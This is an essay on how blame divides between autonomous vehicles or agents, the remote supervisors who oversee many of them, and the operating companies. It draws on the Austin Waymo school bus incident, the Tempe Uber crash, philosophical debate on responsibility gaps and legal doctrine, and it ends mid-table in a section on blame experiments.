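# Dividing Blame Between Autonomous Systems and the Remote Supervisors Who Watch Many of Them

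## What it means to supervise many systems and to divide blame for one

In sparse remote supervision, one person oversees many autonomous systems from a distance and intervenes in only a small part of what they do. Robotaxi companies run their fleets this way, and people who operate drones or software agents have begun to do the same. The person on duty is the supervisor, whatever their job title. The operating company deploys the systems, employs or contracts the supervisors, and decides how many systems each supervisor covers. The developer, often the same company, designs and builds the systems. When one of dozens of systems does harm, all of these parties may have contributed, and neither moral philosophy nor accident law has a settled rule for dividing the blame.

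A small incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 illustrates most of the difficulty, although it did not involve a crash.

### The Austin school bus

At about 7:55 that morning a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Jaguar belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, coming from the opposite direction also stopped. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened next in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car's software sent Waymo's remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

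Five human drivers also passed the bus, four before the agent replied and one following the Waymo. Texas law forbids all six passes, and the human drivers are obviously the people to ticket for theirs. The NTSB account is preliminary, and the board has not yet determined a probable cause.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had already opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Georgia. The agency judged it likely that similar incidents had happened before. Tanya Topka, who directs its defects office, later wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents the Austin school district had documented. She asked whether the company had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted.

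On 10 December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed and NHTSA published, explains the fault. Waymo had long programmed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, a car waiting at a school bus could wrongly compute that it was blocking the bus and set off again to clear the road. Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour in October and sent a fix to every affected car between 5 and 17 November, so the recall formally recorded a repair Waymo had already made. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and of no collisions.

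Waymo believed its cars now handled these encounters better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but the Austin district reported five more incidents in November, after the update. The district had counted 23 incidents by the time the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026, according to Education Week (2026).

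So the car on East Oltorf Street should have been running repaired software, and there are two ways to read what it did. Perhaps the repair worked, since the car stopped and stayed put until a human agent gave it a wrong answer. On that reading, the agent's mistake is a main part of what went wrong. Or perhaps the software was still faulty, since the car needed help to tell whether a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms had active signals. In that case, the agent was a backup who failed to catch the fault.

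Federal investigators at NHTSA are still examining whether the fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that came after it. They opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026. Most of the violations came after the fix, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A query is a request for information and carries no finding of fault, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo says its cars have received no school bus citations since March. NHTSA is keeping the total counts confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the later incidents began with a wrong human answer and how many with the software alone.

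### Four kinds of supervision

The agent in Michigan had not been watching the car before the prompt arrived and could not steer it. People often picture remote supervisors watching cars, steering them, or both, and some do. Much of what is publicly known about the job comes from an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who wrote to seven autonomous vehicle companies in February 2026 and published their replies.

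The most direct kind of supervision is remote driving, in which a person at a distance steers, brakes and accelerates. Most of the seven companies deny doing it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that the trucking company Aurora designed its system so that nobody can drive a truck from outside. Tesla, the exception, wrote in its reply to Markey that its operators may take direct control as a last resort when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a crash report to NHTSA that classifies one Tesla incident as a remote operator collision.

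Software agents have a counterpart to this. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) uses "agent" to mean a program that persists over time and pursues a goal, deciding what to do as it runs, whereas a conventional program follows steps fixed in advance. Operator, the web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in 2025, had a takeover mode in which the user typed and clicked in the agent's browser, for instance to enter a password. Someone who takes the controls of a car or a browser is responsible in a fairly ordinary way for what happens next.

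In continuous monitoring, the machine does the work while a person watches and is responsible for noticing trouble and deciding when to step in. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, comes closest to this among the seven. It says in its letter that staff monitor the robotaxis in its fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car requests help, so the purpose of the monitoring is unclear. A programmer does the same job for software when they watch the running output of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and interrupt it when it goes in the wrong direction.

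Waymo rejects that description of its agents, who assist its cars on request. The industry's standard definition of remote assistance, which the NTSB adopts, is information or advice that a remote human provides to a vehicle in driverless operation. In the procedure that Waymo's letter to Markey describes, a car that meets an ambiguous situation sends a request, and Waymo's system matches it with a free agent certified for that type of question. The agent looks at what the car has sent, usually replies within seconds, and then returns to a pool to await another car's request. Meanwhile the car keeps driving itself, and in the large majority of cases it resolves the question before an answer arrives. Claude Code works in a similar way when it pauses for permission to edit a file or run a command.

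Here the car, rather than the supervisor, has to detect the problem. If the car never sends a request, no supervisor is involved in what follows, and a company can truthfully say that its agents made no mistake.

Companies also review their systems' actions afterward. Tesla audits a selection of remote sessions every week. Waymo logs every exchange between agent and car, and its field monitoring found what it now regards as the first event of the school bus fault. On 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued, though nobody issued a ticket. GitHub's Copilot coding agent works alone on a programming task and submits its changes for a person to read. That person can reject the changes before they go into use, while a reviewer of driving logs can only help prevent later incidents.

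A single company may use several of these at once. Waymo has a tool that would let specially trained staff prompt a stranded car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, although as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. The word "supervisor" can therefore refer to people with different powers over the same car, and an argument about blame that fits one may be wrong for another.

How much power an adviser has is disputed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that the car can use or reject what an agent tells it. This is a real safeguard when the agent suggests a path, since the car's own sensors can detect a cyclist in the way. It is less clear how much protection it offers when the agent answers a question of fact. If the car requests help because it cannot detect whether the signals are active, it has little information to check the reply against. *Remote Back Seat Operators*,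 from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, draws a similar conclusion, treating the Austin incident as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

### Seventy people and three thousand cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any moment for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. The ratio in practice is lower, because some of the cars are always charging, being cleaned or standing idle. About half of the agents are in the Philippines, and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. The 70 includes the more senior staff who deal with collisions and the police, all of whom are in the United States.

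Waymo's fleet has grown since. Two recalls reported on 30 November 2026 appear to cover all of its driverless cars, which *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts at 4,488. With seventy agents, that would be 64 cars per agent, but the staffing figure is nine months older than the fleet figure and has probably changed. Claims Journal carried reports in October that the company plans a fleet of 20,000.

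Requests go to a common pool, so a ratio of 43 cars to one agent does not mean that each agent watches a particular set of 43 cars. Each agent's load depends on how often the cars send requests. By a rough calculation from Waymo's other figures, 400,000 paid trips a week come to about 2,400 an hour, or 34 for each agent on duty. If every trip produced one request that needed a human answer, an agent would get one about every 1 minute 45 seconds. If one trip in twenty did, an agent would get fewer than two an hour. The first job would be hurried and the second dull, and they would go wrong in different ways. These averages also leave out surges in requests, such as the one that followed the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

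Knowing how often humans intervene would settle this, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey. May Mobility argued that the figures change quickly and that comparisons between companies could mislead. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. Motional gave no total, only a breakdown by type, in which help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent. Waymo called the rate a trade secret and said the raw number of requests is not material to judging its system, since so many of them need no answer. It also listed the ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, although the same letter gives the number of agents and the number of cars.

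The companies may have honest commercial reasons for this, but it prevents outsiders from knowing whether the agent who answered "No" was handling the first request of the hour or the thirtieth.

### Senses of "responsible"

People who agree on every fact about the Austin incident can still disagree about who was responsible, because "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four of them, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

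Causal responsibility is the broadest kind, since a party need only be *a* cause of what happened. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. In Austin the set might contain the bus with its arms out, the waiting car, software that treats "No" as clearance to proceed, and the agent's "No". Without that answer the remaining conditions would not suffice, so it was a cause. The software's design passes the same test. Both conclusions assume that the car would otherwise have kept waiting, which is likely but not certain, given how often Waymo's cars resolve their own questions. The car is also a cause, but Porter and colleagues hold that it bears no moral or legal responsibility because it cannot choose to act otherwise.

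Role responsibility means the tasks and duties that come with a position. The agent's task was to answer the prompt correctly. Waymo's tasks included training the agent, designing the prompt and deciding what the car would do with the reply. Porter and colleagues add criteria for whether it is appropriate to give somebody a role: the duty should be clear and suited to its context, the person should be able to carry it out with the support available, and it should not conflict with the person's other duties. The last criterion is relevant here because Waymo measures its agents on both correctness and handling time, which can conflict when an image is hard to read. Nobody has shown that they did on 12 January.

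Moral responsibility goes further than either. An act may be attributable to a person, who may also deserve blame for it. Blame normally requires some control over the outcome and some knowledge of what was at stake, and the public record contains little about both. The agent controlled only one word. Whether the agent could see the stop arms depends on the images that reached Michigan, which the NTSB has not described. The agent is blameworthy if the picture was clear and the agent did not look properly. If the picture was stale or the arms were out of frame, the agent still made the mistake but is largely not to blame for it.

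Legal liability is exposure to a penalty or an order to pay. Several of Waymo's encounters with school buses led to traffic citations, but none so far has required a court to divide liability between the company and the agent. The agent may have faced a different penalty, since Waymo's stated policy is "instant decertification for mistakes", followed by remedial training. An employer can thus hold a supervisor responsible in practice without anyone deciding that the supervisor was to blame.

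Suppose the Austin car had struck a child. This is plausible, since in one of the 19 incidents on the district's list, a driverless car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Four legal ideas would then bear on how to divide liability.

Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take in the same position, where the defendant owed the victim that care and the failure caused the harm. A jury would consider whether a reasonable agent, seeing the same images for the same few seconds, would have answered "No". It could also consider whether a reasonable company would have trained and staffed the service as Waymo did.

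Product liability holds a manufacturer or seller responsible for harm caused by a defect in its product, in some cases without proof that anyone was careless. The alleged defect might be software that could not recognise a school bus's signals, or a design that let the car proceed on a single unchecked answer.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. It would readily make Waymo liable for an agent on its own payroll, but less surely for one who works for an outside vendor. This distinction may matter because Waymo oversees its Philippine agents through vendor partners.

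Comparative fault assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility and bases what that party pays or recovers on that percentage. A jury might assign 10 per cent to the agent and 90 per cent to Waymo. If the agent were a Waymo employee, though, vicarious liability would normally make Waymo liable for the agent's 10 per cent too.

### The rival answers

One view is that the supervisor should bear the blame, at least where a trained person had the relevant information and the power to prevent the harm, and got it wrong. An opposing view is that supervisors in these jobs mostly take the blame for failures they could not control. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car built to absorb the impact of a crash. A third view is that the company should answer for both machine and supervisor, since it chose the software, the staffing and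 the number of systems each supervisor watches. A fourth view is that the parties should share responsibility in proportion to what each did.

Defenders of the four answers disagree partly about justice, but much of their disagreement is about facts. They need to know how many systems one person can supervise before performance falls off, and whether people who step in only occasionally notice trouble and judge it well. They also need to know how much a supervisor's presence changes the chance of harm, because under any of the four answers it is hard to defend blaming someone who could have made no difference. Some oversight is only nominal, so investigators need a way to tell when an occasional check gives the supervisor a real chance to change the outcome. In the Austin case, they would need to find out what the agent saw, how long the agent had to look at it, and what the car would have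 done if the agent had answered "Yes" or had not answered.

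## The case for holding the supervisor responsible

The argument for blaming the supervisor has four premises:

1. The supervisor accepted the job of overseeing the system.
2. The supervisor had the authority and the means to stop the harm.
3. The supervisor knew of the danger, or would have known of it by doing the job properly.
4. The supervisor failed to act, or acted wrongly.

People already blame a lifeguard who reads a novel while a swimmer drowns, even though the lifeguard did nothing to the swimmer, because others relied on the lifeguard to watch. On this view, much the same reasoning applies to a supervisor who watches a machine. Supervisors also have more reason to pay attention if they expect to be blamed for their lapses.

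Anyone who wants to excuse a supervisor therefore has to show that at least one premise is false, or true only to a degree. The premises best fit a 2018 case in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian while the person at the wheel was looking down.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat of a Volvo that Uber was using to test experimental driving software on a route through Tempe, Arizona. Her job was to watch the road and the software, keep her hands and foot near the controls, and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 pm the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk.

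The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous positions each time the classification changed. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, so it never predicted her path. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, in case it was a false alarm or the driver took over. After that, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently.

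Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console about six seconds before impact and looked up again with about one second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Over the whole trip on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the car's moving time looking down at the same spot, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her account was streaming a television show throughout. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

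Her lawyers disputed part of this. In *Demand For Dismissal*, Kratter and Morrison (2022) wrote that she was only listening to the show, which Uber allowed, on a personal phone that lay on the passenger seat. They said the device by her knee was a work phone, on which she was checking messages that Uber required her to monitor. This is advocacy, and it conflicts with what Vasquez told the NTSB. She said the company phone was on the passenger seat and she had been using the car's tablet, though the tablet's data showed no such use. No trial tested either account. The dispute matters here because, if the lawyers were right, Vasquez was neglecting one part of her job to do another.

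The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed several failings at Uber as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Managers rarely reviewed the cabin videos, even though they had caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver*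 (2019).

The NTSB determines probable cause to prevent further accidents and does not assign blame, so its ranking of causes does not settle who deserved punishment.

Prosecutors had to decide that separately. Tempe is in Maricopa County, but that county's prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the county attorney in neighbouring Yavapai County. Polk (2019) concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. She wrote eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, so she did not have its final findings about Uber's management. Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

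The case then went back to Maricopa County, where a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, a felony that ABC15 reported carries at least a year in prison. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment. At the hearing, described in NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame because sending her out without a second employee had made a crash a matter of time. He asked for six months of unsupervised probation. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation, after which the court may reclassify the offence as a misdemeanour.

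Brady's remark summarizes the four-premise argument, which is a good one here. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She had a brake pedal and a clear view of the road. Uber's failings do not make any of the premises false. They show that other people were at fault too, but blaming others does not automatically leave less blame for her. The failings may still reduce how much blame she deserves. The NTSB described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that seldom fails. It is harsh to blame someone heavily for a lapse that her employer should have expected.

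### The responsibility gap

Vasquez could have stopped the car herself. The argument is harder to apply to someone who oversees a system but takes no part in its individual decisions. The main objection comes from philosophers who think that nobody is responsible in such cases.

Andreas Matthias raised this in 2004 about machines that learn, writing that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in Himmelreich 2019, *Responsibility for Killer Robots*). Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007 and argued by elimination. The programmers cannot fully predict or control what the weapon will do. The commanding officer's orders do not fully determine what it does. The weapon itself cannot suffer punishment, so blaming it makes no sense. Sparrow finds the resulting responsibility gap intolerable because he holds that a just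 war requires somebody to be responsible for the killing. If he is right, the premise about authority fails for supervisors as well, at least where the machine makes its choices without them.

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, thinks the objection exaggerates how independent these machines are. A self-driving car pursues goals and follows rules, so he is willing to call it an agent of a kind. But people choose its goals, watch over it, and can stop it or rewrite its software. He therefore treats human and machine as a hierarchical team in which the human supervises. He compares them to an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult, who had the idea, watches and would step in if necessary. We hold the adult responsible. Nyholm says much the same about a person who supervises an automated car while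 riding in it and would take over if needed. The machine's unpredictability is no excuse, since someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that behaves at random is responsible for the damage.

This is a good reply to the claim that *nobody* is responsible, but a weaker argument for blaming the supervisor in particular. The adult in the bank robbery started it, whereas a supervisor at a desk usually joins an operation that somebody else started. Nyholm says that responsibility may lie mainly with a car's makers where they monitor it and keep updating it. He suggests asking who can stop the car, whose preferences its driving style follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who broadly understands how it works. In Tempe, Vasquez could stop the car and had the best view of what it was doing, while Uber had determined how it drove. When a remote agent hears from a car only when it sends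 a question, the answer is nearly always the company. Nyholm also concedes that there could be real gaps in responsibility if people lost control of their machines altogether.

Himmelreich defends the bolder claim that a commander can be responsible for harm they neither chose nor wanted. He imagines an autonomous drone with orders to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. It mistakes surrendering soldiers for a legitimate target and bombs them.

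Himmelreich's reply to Matthias and Sparrow depends on a definition of control. A person controls an outcome if there is some order they could give such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if they gave it and would not occur if they didn't. By this test, the commander did not control the bombing of those particular soldiers, because in slightly different circumstances the same order would have led the drone to bomb someone else, or nobody. But the commander did control whether there was a drone in the air that might bomb people. Himmelreich calls this more general outcome probabilistic, meaning in ordinary terms that the commander controlled the risk.

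Himmelreich supports this with the case of a killer who has two captives and switches on a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer has no control over which captive dies but is obviously responsible for the death. Unlike the killer, the commander has good intentions, so Himmelreich adds a second case. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the danger, and both the climber and a ranger die. The leader must answer for that decision by explaining it and perhaps apologising, but is to blame only if it was negligent or reckless. Himmelreich thinks commanders can rarely plead ignorance, because everyone knows that soldiers and machines sometimes misidentify targets.

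If this is right, there is no gap in the drone case, at least as far as control is concerned. But as Himmelreich notes, the argument covers only commanders who have a real choice about whether to deploy the weapon. Supervisors of fleets generally have no such choice. If one of Waymo's remote agents calls in sick, the cars still go out and another agent takes the questions, so the risk doesn't depend on whether that agent turns up for work. By Himmelreich's test, control lies with whoever decides how many cars to put on the road and how many people to assign to assist them.

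Supervisors who monitor control where they direct their attention, and each look at one system leaves the others unwatched. It seems reasonable to make a supervisor answerable for dividing that attention sensibly, much as a triage nurse is answerable for the order in which patients are seen. Himmelreich does not say which ways of dividing it would be negligent, when a person who is answerable is also blameworthy, or how improbable an event can be and still count as part of the risk that someone took. These are large omissions when a supervisor oversees 40 machines that each rarely fail.

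### What the law expects of commanders

A similar problem arises in international criminal law, since generals are often far away when their troops commit crimes. The doctrine of superior responsibility is useful here because it sets out in detail when to blame someone for failing to restrain many others. It applies to international crimes such as war crimes, so it would not govern a robotaxi crash.

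Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, sets out three elements of superior responsibility. There must be a relationship of superior and subordinate, which depends on "effective control". The superior must have known of the crimes, or the law must treat them as if they knew. They must also have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes.

Effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities. When the International Criminal Court tried the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, the trial judges listed signs of it, including the power to give orders and make sure troops follow them, to discipline and replace people, and to send forces into an area or withdraw them. Someone overseeing 40 machines may be able to stop any one of them, but the company has the power to withdraw the fleet,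 restrict its routes or change its software. This element therefore applies only in part to a remote supervisor.

Courts differ on what a superior must have known to be held responsible. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda asked whether the superior had reason to know. The International Criminal Court convicts military commanders who "should have known", but civilian superiors must have "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes. The civilian standard seems fairer for a remote supervisor in an office, and someone who misses something on a screen they were not watching has not consciously disregarded anything. The military standard would hold more supervisors responsible, but it makes sense only if they had some way of finding out about the problem. For someone watching 40 machines, that usually means an alert, which the developer designs.

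The duty to prevent covers only measures within the superior's power. Courts have mentioned training troops properly, obtaining reports on their conduct, and planning operations to reduce the risk of crimes. In a fleet, managers do these jobs. Distance can also limit what the law requires of a superior. The trial judges convicted Bemba in 2016, but the appeals judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges gave too little weight to the difficulties he faced as a remote commander with troops in another country.

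The duty to punish does not carry over at all, because nobody can discipline a car. Spadaro thinks this is one reason a machine cannot be a subordinate in the legal sense. Another is that a superior's liability derives from a subordinate's crime, and a machine cannot form the intent that a crime requires. Buchan and Tsagourias, two legal scholars she argues against, believe the doctrine can extend to machines. They point out that a commander can withdraw an autonomous weapon or limit where and when it operates, and they think a forbidden act is enough, even without criminal intent. Spadaro answers that commanders make such decisions about all their weapons, including missiles, which nobody considers subordinates.

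She has the stronger legal argument. For moral purposes, however, a duty to report is a fairly good substitute for the duty to punish. A supervisor who sees the same dangerous fault on every shift and never reports it would share the blame for the eventual accident, even if nobody could have prevented it at the last moment.

The doctrine fits a fleet better one level up, with the supervisor as the subordinate and a manager as the superior. Spadaro argues that once a weapon has malfunctioned unlawfully, its operators and their superiors are on notice, and a superior may have to take it out of service until it is fixed. By analogy, Uber's managers were on notice about phone use after catching 18 operators using their phones. In Tempe, though, the criminal courts punished only the subordinate.

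### From one car to forty

The case for blaming a supervisor is strongest for Vasquez because she had one car and one road to watch, with the controls in front of her. All four premises weaken as a supervisor watches more systems, though for different reasons.

In accepting the role, Vasquez agreed to a definite task that one person can do, at least for a while. A supervisor of 40 systems agrees to a task whose difficulty depends on how many systems the operating company assigns to each person, and the company can change that number. Taking the job is a promise to make a proper effort, but it would be unreasonable to read it as a promise to catch everything.

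Authority over many systems is weaker because a person can generally use it on only one at a time. A supervisor with 40 stop buttons formally has 40 times the power that Vasquez had, but may have to choose between two cars if both have an emergency at once. In remote assistance, the supervisor may have no stop button.

The loss is greatest for knowledge. Suppose a supervisor watches 40 video feeds in strict rotation for two seconds each, so that each feed comes round every 80 seconds. If a hazard allows four seconds for a response, the most the NTSB thought an attentive driver would have had in Tempe, the supervisor will turn to the right feed in time about once in twenty times. Even a perfectly diligent supervisor whose attention never lapsed would miss the other nineteen. An alarm would help if it came early enough, but Uber's software sounded its alert about 0.2 seconds before impact,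 too late for anyone to respond.

Some philosophers think the premise about knowledge is weak even for a single car. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, whom Nyholm discusses, argue that accidents with automated cars will be so rare that it is unfair to expect users to stay attentive enough to intervene. This argument is a weak defence of Vasquez, who was paid to test software that everyone expected to fail sometimes. It is more persuasive as a defence of someone supervising 40 mature systems that almost never fail.

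Lastly, whether someone failed to act depends on what they ought to have been doing at the time. Vasquez had nothing more important to look at than the road, unless her lawyers were right about the work messages. A supervisor has not neglected anything if one car hits a cyclist while she is helping another around a fallen tree.

A supervisor who falls asleep or watches television for the whole shift is still at fault, however many systems they were assigned, because they broke the promise they made in taking the job. But if a diligent colleague would have missed the same accident nineteen times out of twenty, it is hard to blame the supervisor for the death as well as for the inattention. The lifeguard who was reading a novel is different, because a lifeguard who was watching would probably have saved the swimmer.

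### Wrong answers and failures to look

Vasquez failed to look, while the agent in the Austin school bus incident gave a wrong answer. It is not obvious which error is more blameworthy.

When someone supervises one car, failing to look is usually worse than giving a wrong answer. Failing to look tends to involve a choice, often a repeated one. Vasquez looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She may not have been able to avoid Herzberg once she looked up, but that is a poor excuse because she had put herself in that position. Philosophers who hold what Himmelreich calls tracing theories argue more generally that a person can be responsible for something beyond their control if it traces back to an earlier act they did control. Someone who gives a wrong answer, by contrast, may have been trying hard and misread a blurry picture.

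On the other hand, a wrong answer can create a new danger by setting a stationary car in motion, whereas a supervisor who fails to look leaves in place a danger the machine created. The supervisor who answers may also have more control in Himmelreich's sense. If the car proceeds after a "No" and waits after a "Yes", the reply determines what happens at that particular bus stop.

When a supervisor has 40 machines to watch, failing to look at the right one is normal and mostly innocent. A request for help removes much of that excuse, because the supervisor then knows which machine needs attention and what the problem is. A supervisor who replies carelessly is more blameworthy than one who happened to be looking elsewhere, if the picture was clear and there was enough time to study it.

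## The case that supervisors are blamed for failures they could not control

Investigators found fault with both Uber and Vasquez after the Tempe crash, but the criminal courts punished only Vasquez. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this is a pattern. When a highly automated system fails, people tend to blame whoever was nearest to it, even if that person had little control over what it did.

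### How blame ends up with the nearest person

Elish's premise is that engineers transfer most of the control over a system to software and keep a human for the situations the software cannot handle, but the rules about who is responsible for the system stay the same. American aviation regulations, for instance, still make the pilot "directly responsible" for an aircraft that the autopilot flies most of the time.

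The human then has a job that people do badly. They have to take over at the worst moment, after long periods of monitoring have left them out of practice and only half aware of what is going on. If they fail, their mistake is the most visible one, especially when the machine did what its designers specified. The technology keeps its good reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator", even if nobody planned it.

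Elish's oldest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to how others explained it. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline, and a presidential commission later wrote that "except for human failures" it would have been minor. Yet the designers had given the operators misleading information, and managers had ignored the clogging filters that started the accident.

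The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 also involved lost skill. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. A junior pilot, who had spent most of his career monitoring automated Airbuses, pulled the nose up and stalled the plane. The nose was soon so high that the computer rejected its own readings and stopped the stall warning, which came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the correct response to a stall. All 228 people on board died. French investigators listed training and instrument feedback among the causes, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed.

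Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The screen showed the technician that no dose had been delivered when it had, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technician also had no way of knowing that anything was wrong. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. The Tempe crash fits this pattern. Soon after it, the police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, two months before the NTSB's preliminary report described the software failures.

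These cases make the idea plausible but cannot show how common the pattern is, because Elish chose them to illustrate it. Much of her evidence consists of headlines, and she leaves legal liability aside. Her phrase "limited control" covers two complaints, that people blame a supervisor who did nothing wrong and that a supervisor who did something wrong also takes other people's share of the blame. Vasquez can make only the second complaint, which does not clear her of her own share.

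### Koopman on remote assistance

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for over 25 years, thinks robotaxi companies are heading the same way. His *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, written before the Austin school bus incident, sums up the industry's position that if the remote operator has no steering wheel, the computer is driving, so the computer, not the human, is responsible for safety.

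Koopman replies that assistants help decide what colour a traffic light is, whether a shape in the road is a person, and whether a car can safely move after a crash. A wrong answer to any of these questions could kill someone. In January 2024 a Waymo drove through a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably while reacting to the car, though there were no reports of injuries. Yoshida's *Remote Operators and Their Accountability* also reports Koopman's observation that when people ask companies about their remote staff's qualifications, the companies talk about safety records and close monitoring, which would be odd if the job had nothing to do with safety.

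Taken literally, the industry's position would protect assistants from blame. Koopman doubts that companies would hold to it after a serious crash, when they could "hang an employee out to dry" instead of taking the blame themselves. He worries that companies will deny the assistants' influence when denial helps them avoid regulation, but assert it when they need someone to blame.

The companies' main reply is that the car can reject bad advice, though in Austin it did not. One incident cannot show that cars never overrule their assistants, and how often they catch wrong answers matters more than whether they can. But if the car makes the final decision, then accepting a wrong answer is the car's failure, and the company is responsible for the car. Koopman would make this the rule and strongly advises against holding the assistants responsible instead.

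Koopman emphasises how much power remote assistants have, while Elish emphasises how little operators have. The Austin incident shows that both can be right. The agent's "No" may have decided what the car did next, but the agent did not choose the question, the images, or the software that treated a single answer as clearance to proceed.

The Austin agent has not become a moral crumple zone in public, because federal investigators have directed their questions at Waymo. That would change if Waymo or a court blamed the failure entirely on the agent's wrong answer. Instant decertification could have a similar effect out of public view.

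### Experiments on blame

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested whether ordinary people blame humans more than machines, using stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. Each shared-control car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who was supposed to monitor the first and correct its errors. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame on a 100-point scale and, in the first three studies, also rated how much each had caused the death.

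In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. Participants blamed whoever swerved, whether human or machine. In other stories, the primary driver was heading for a pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing, so both were at fault. Participants blamed the human more for these shared failures in all five studies, though the size of the difference varied widely.

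| Study by Awad and colleagues | Participants in the analysis | Extra points for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|
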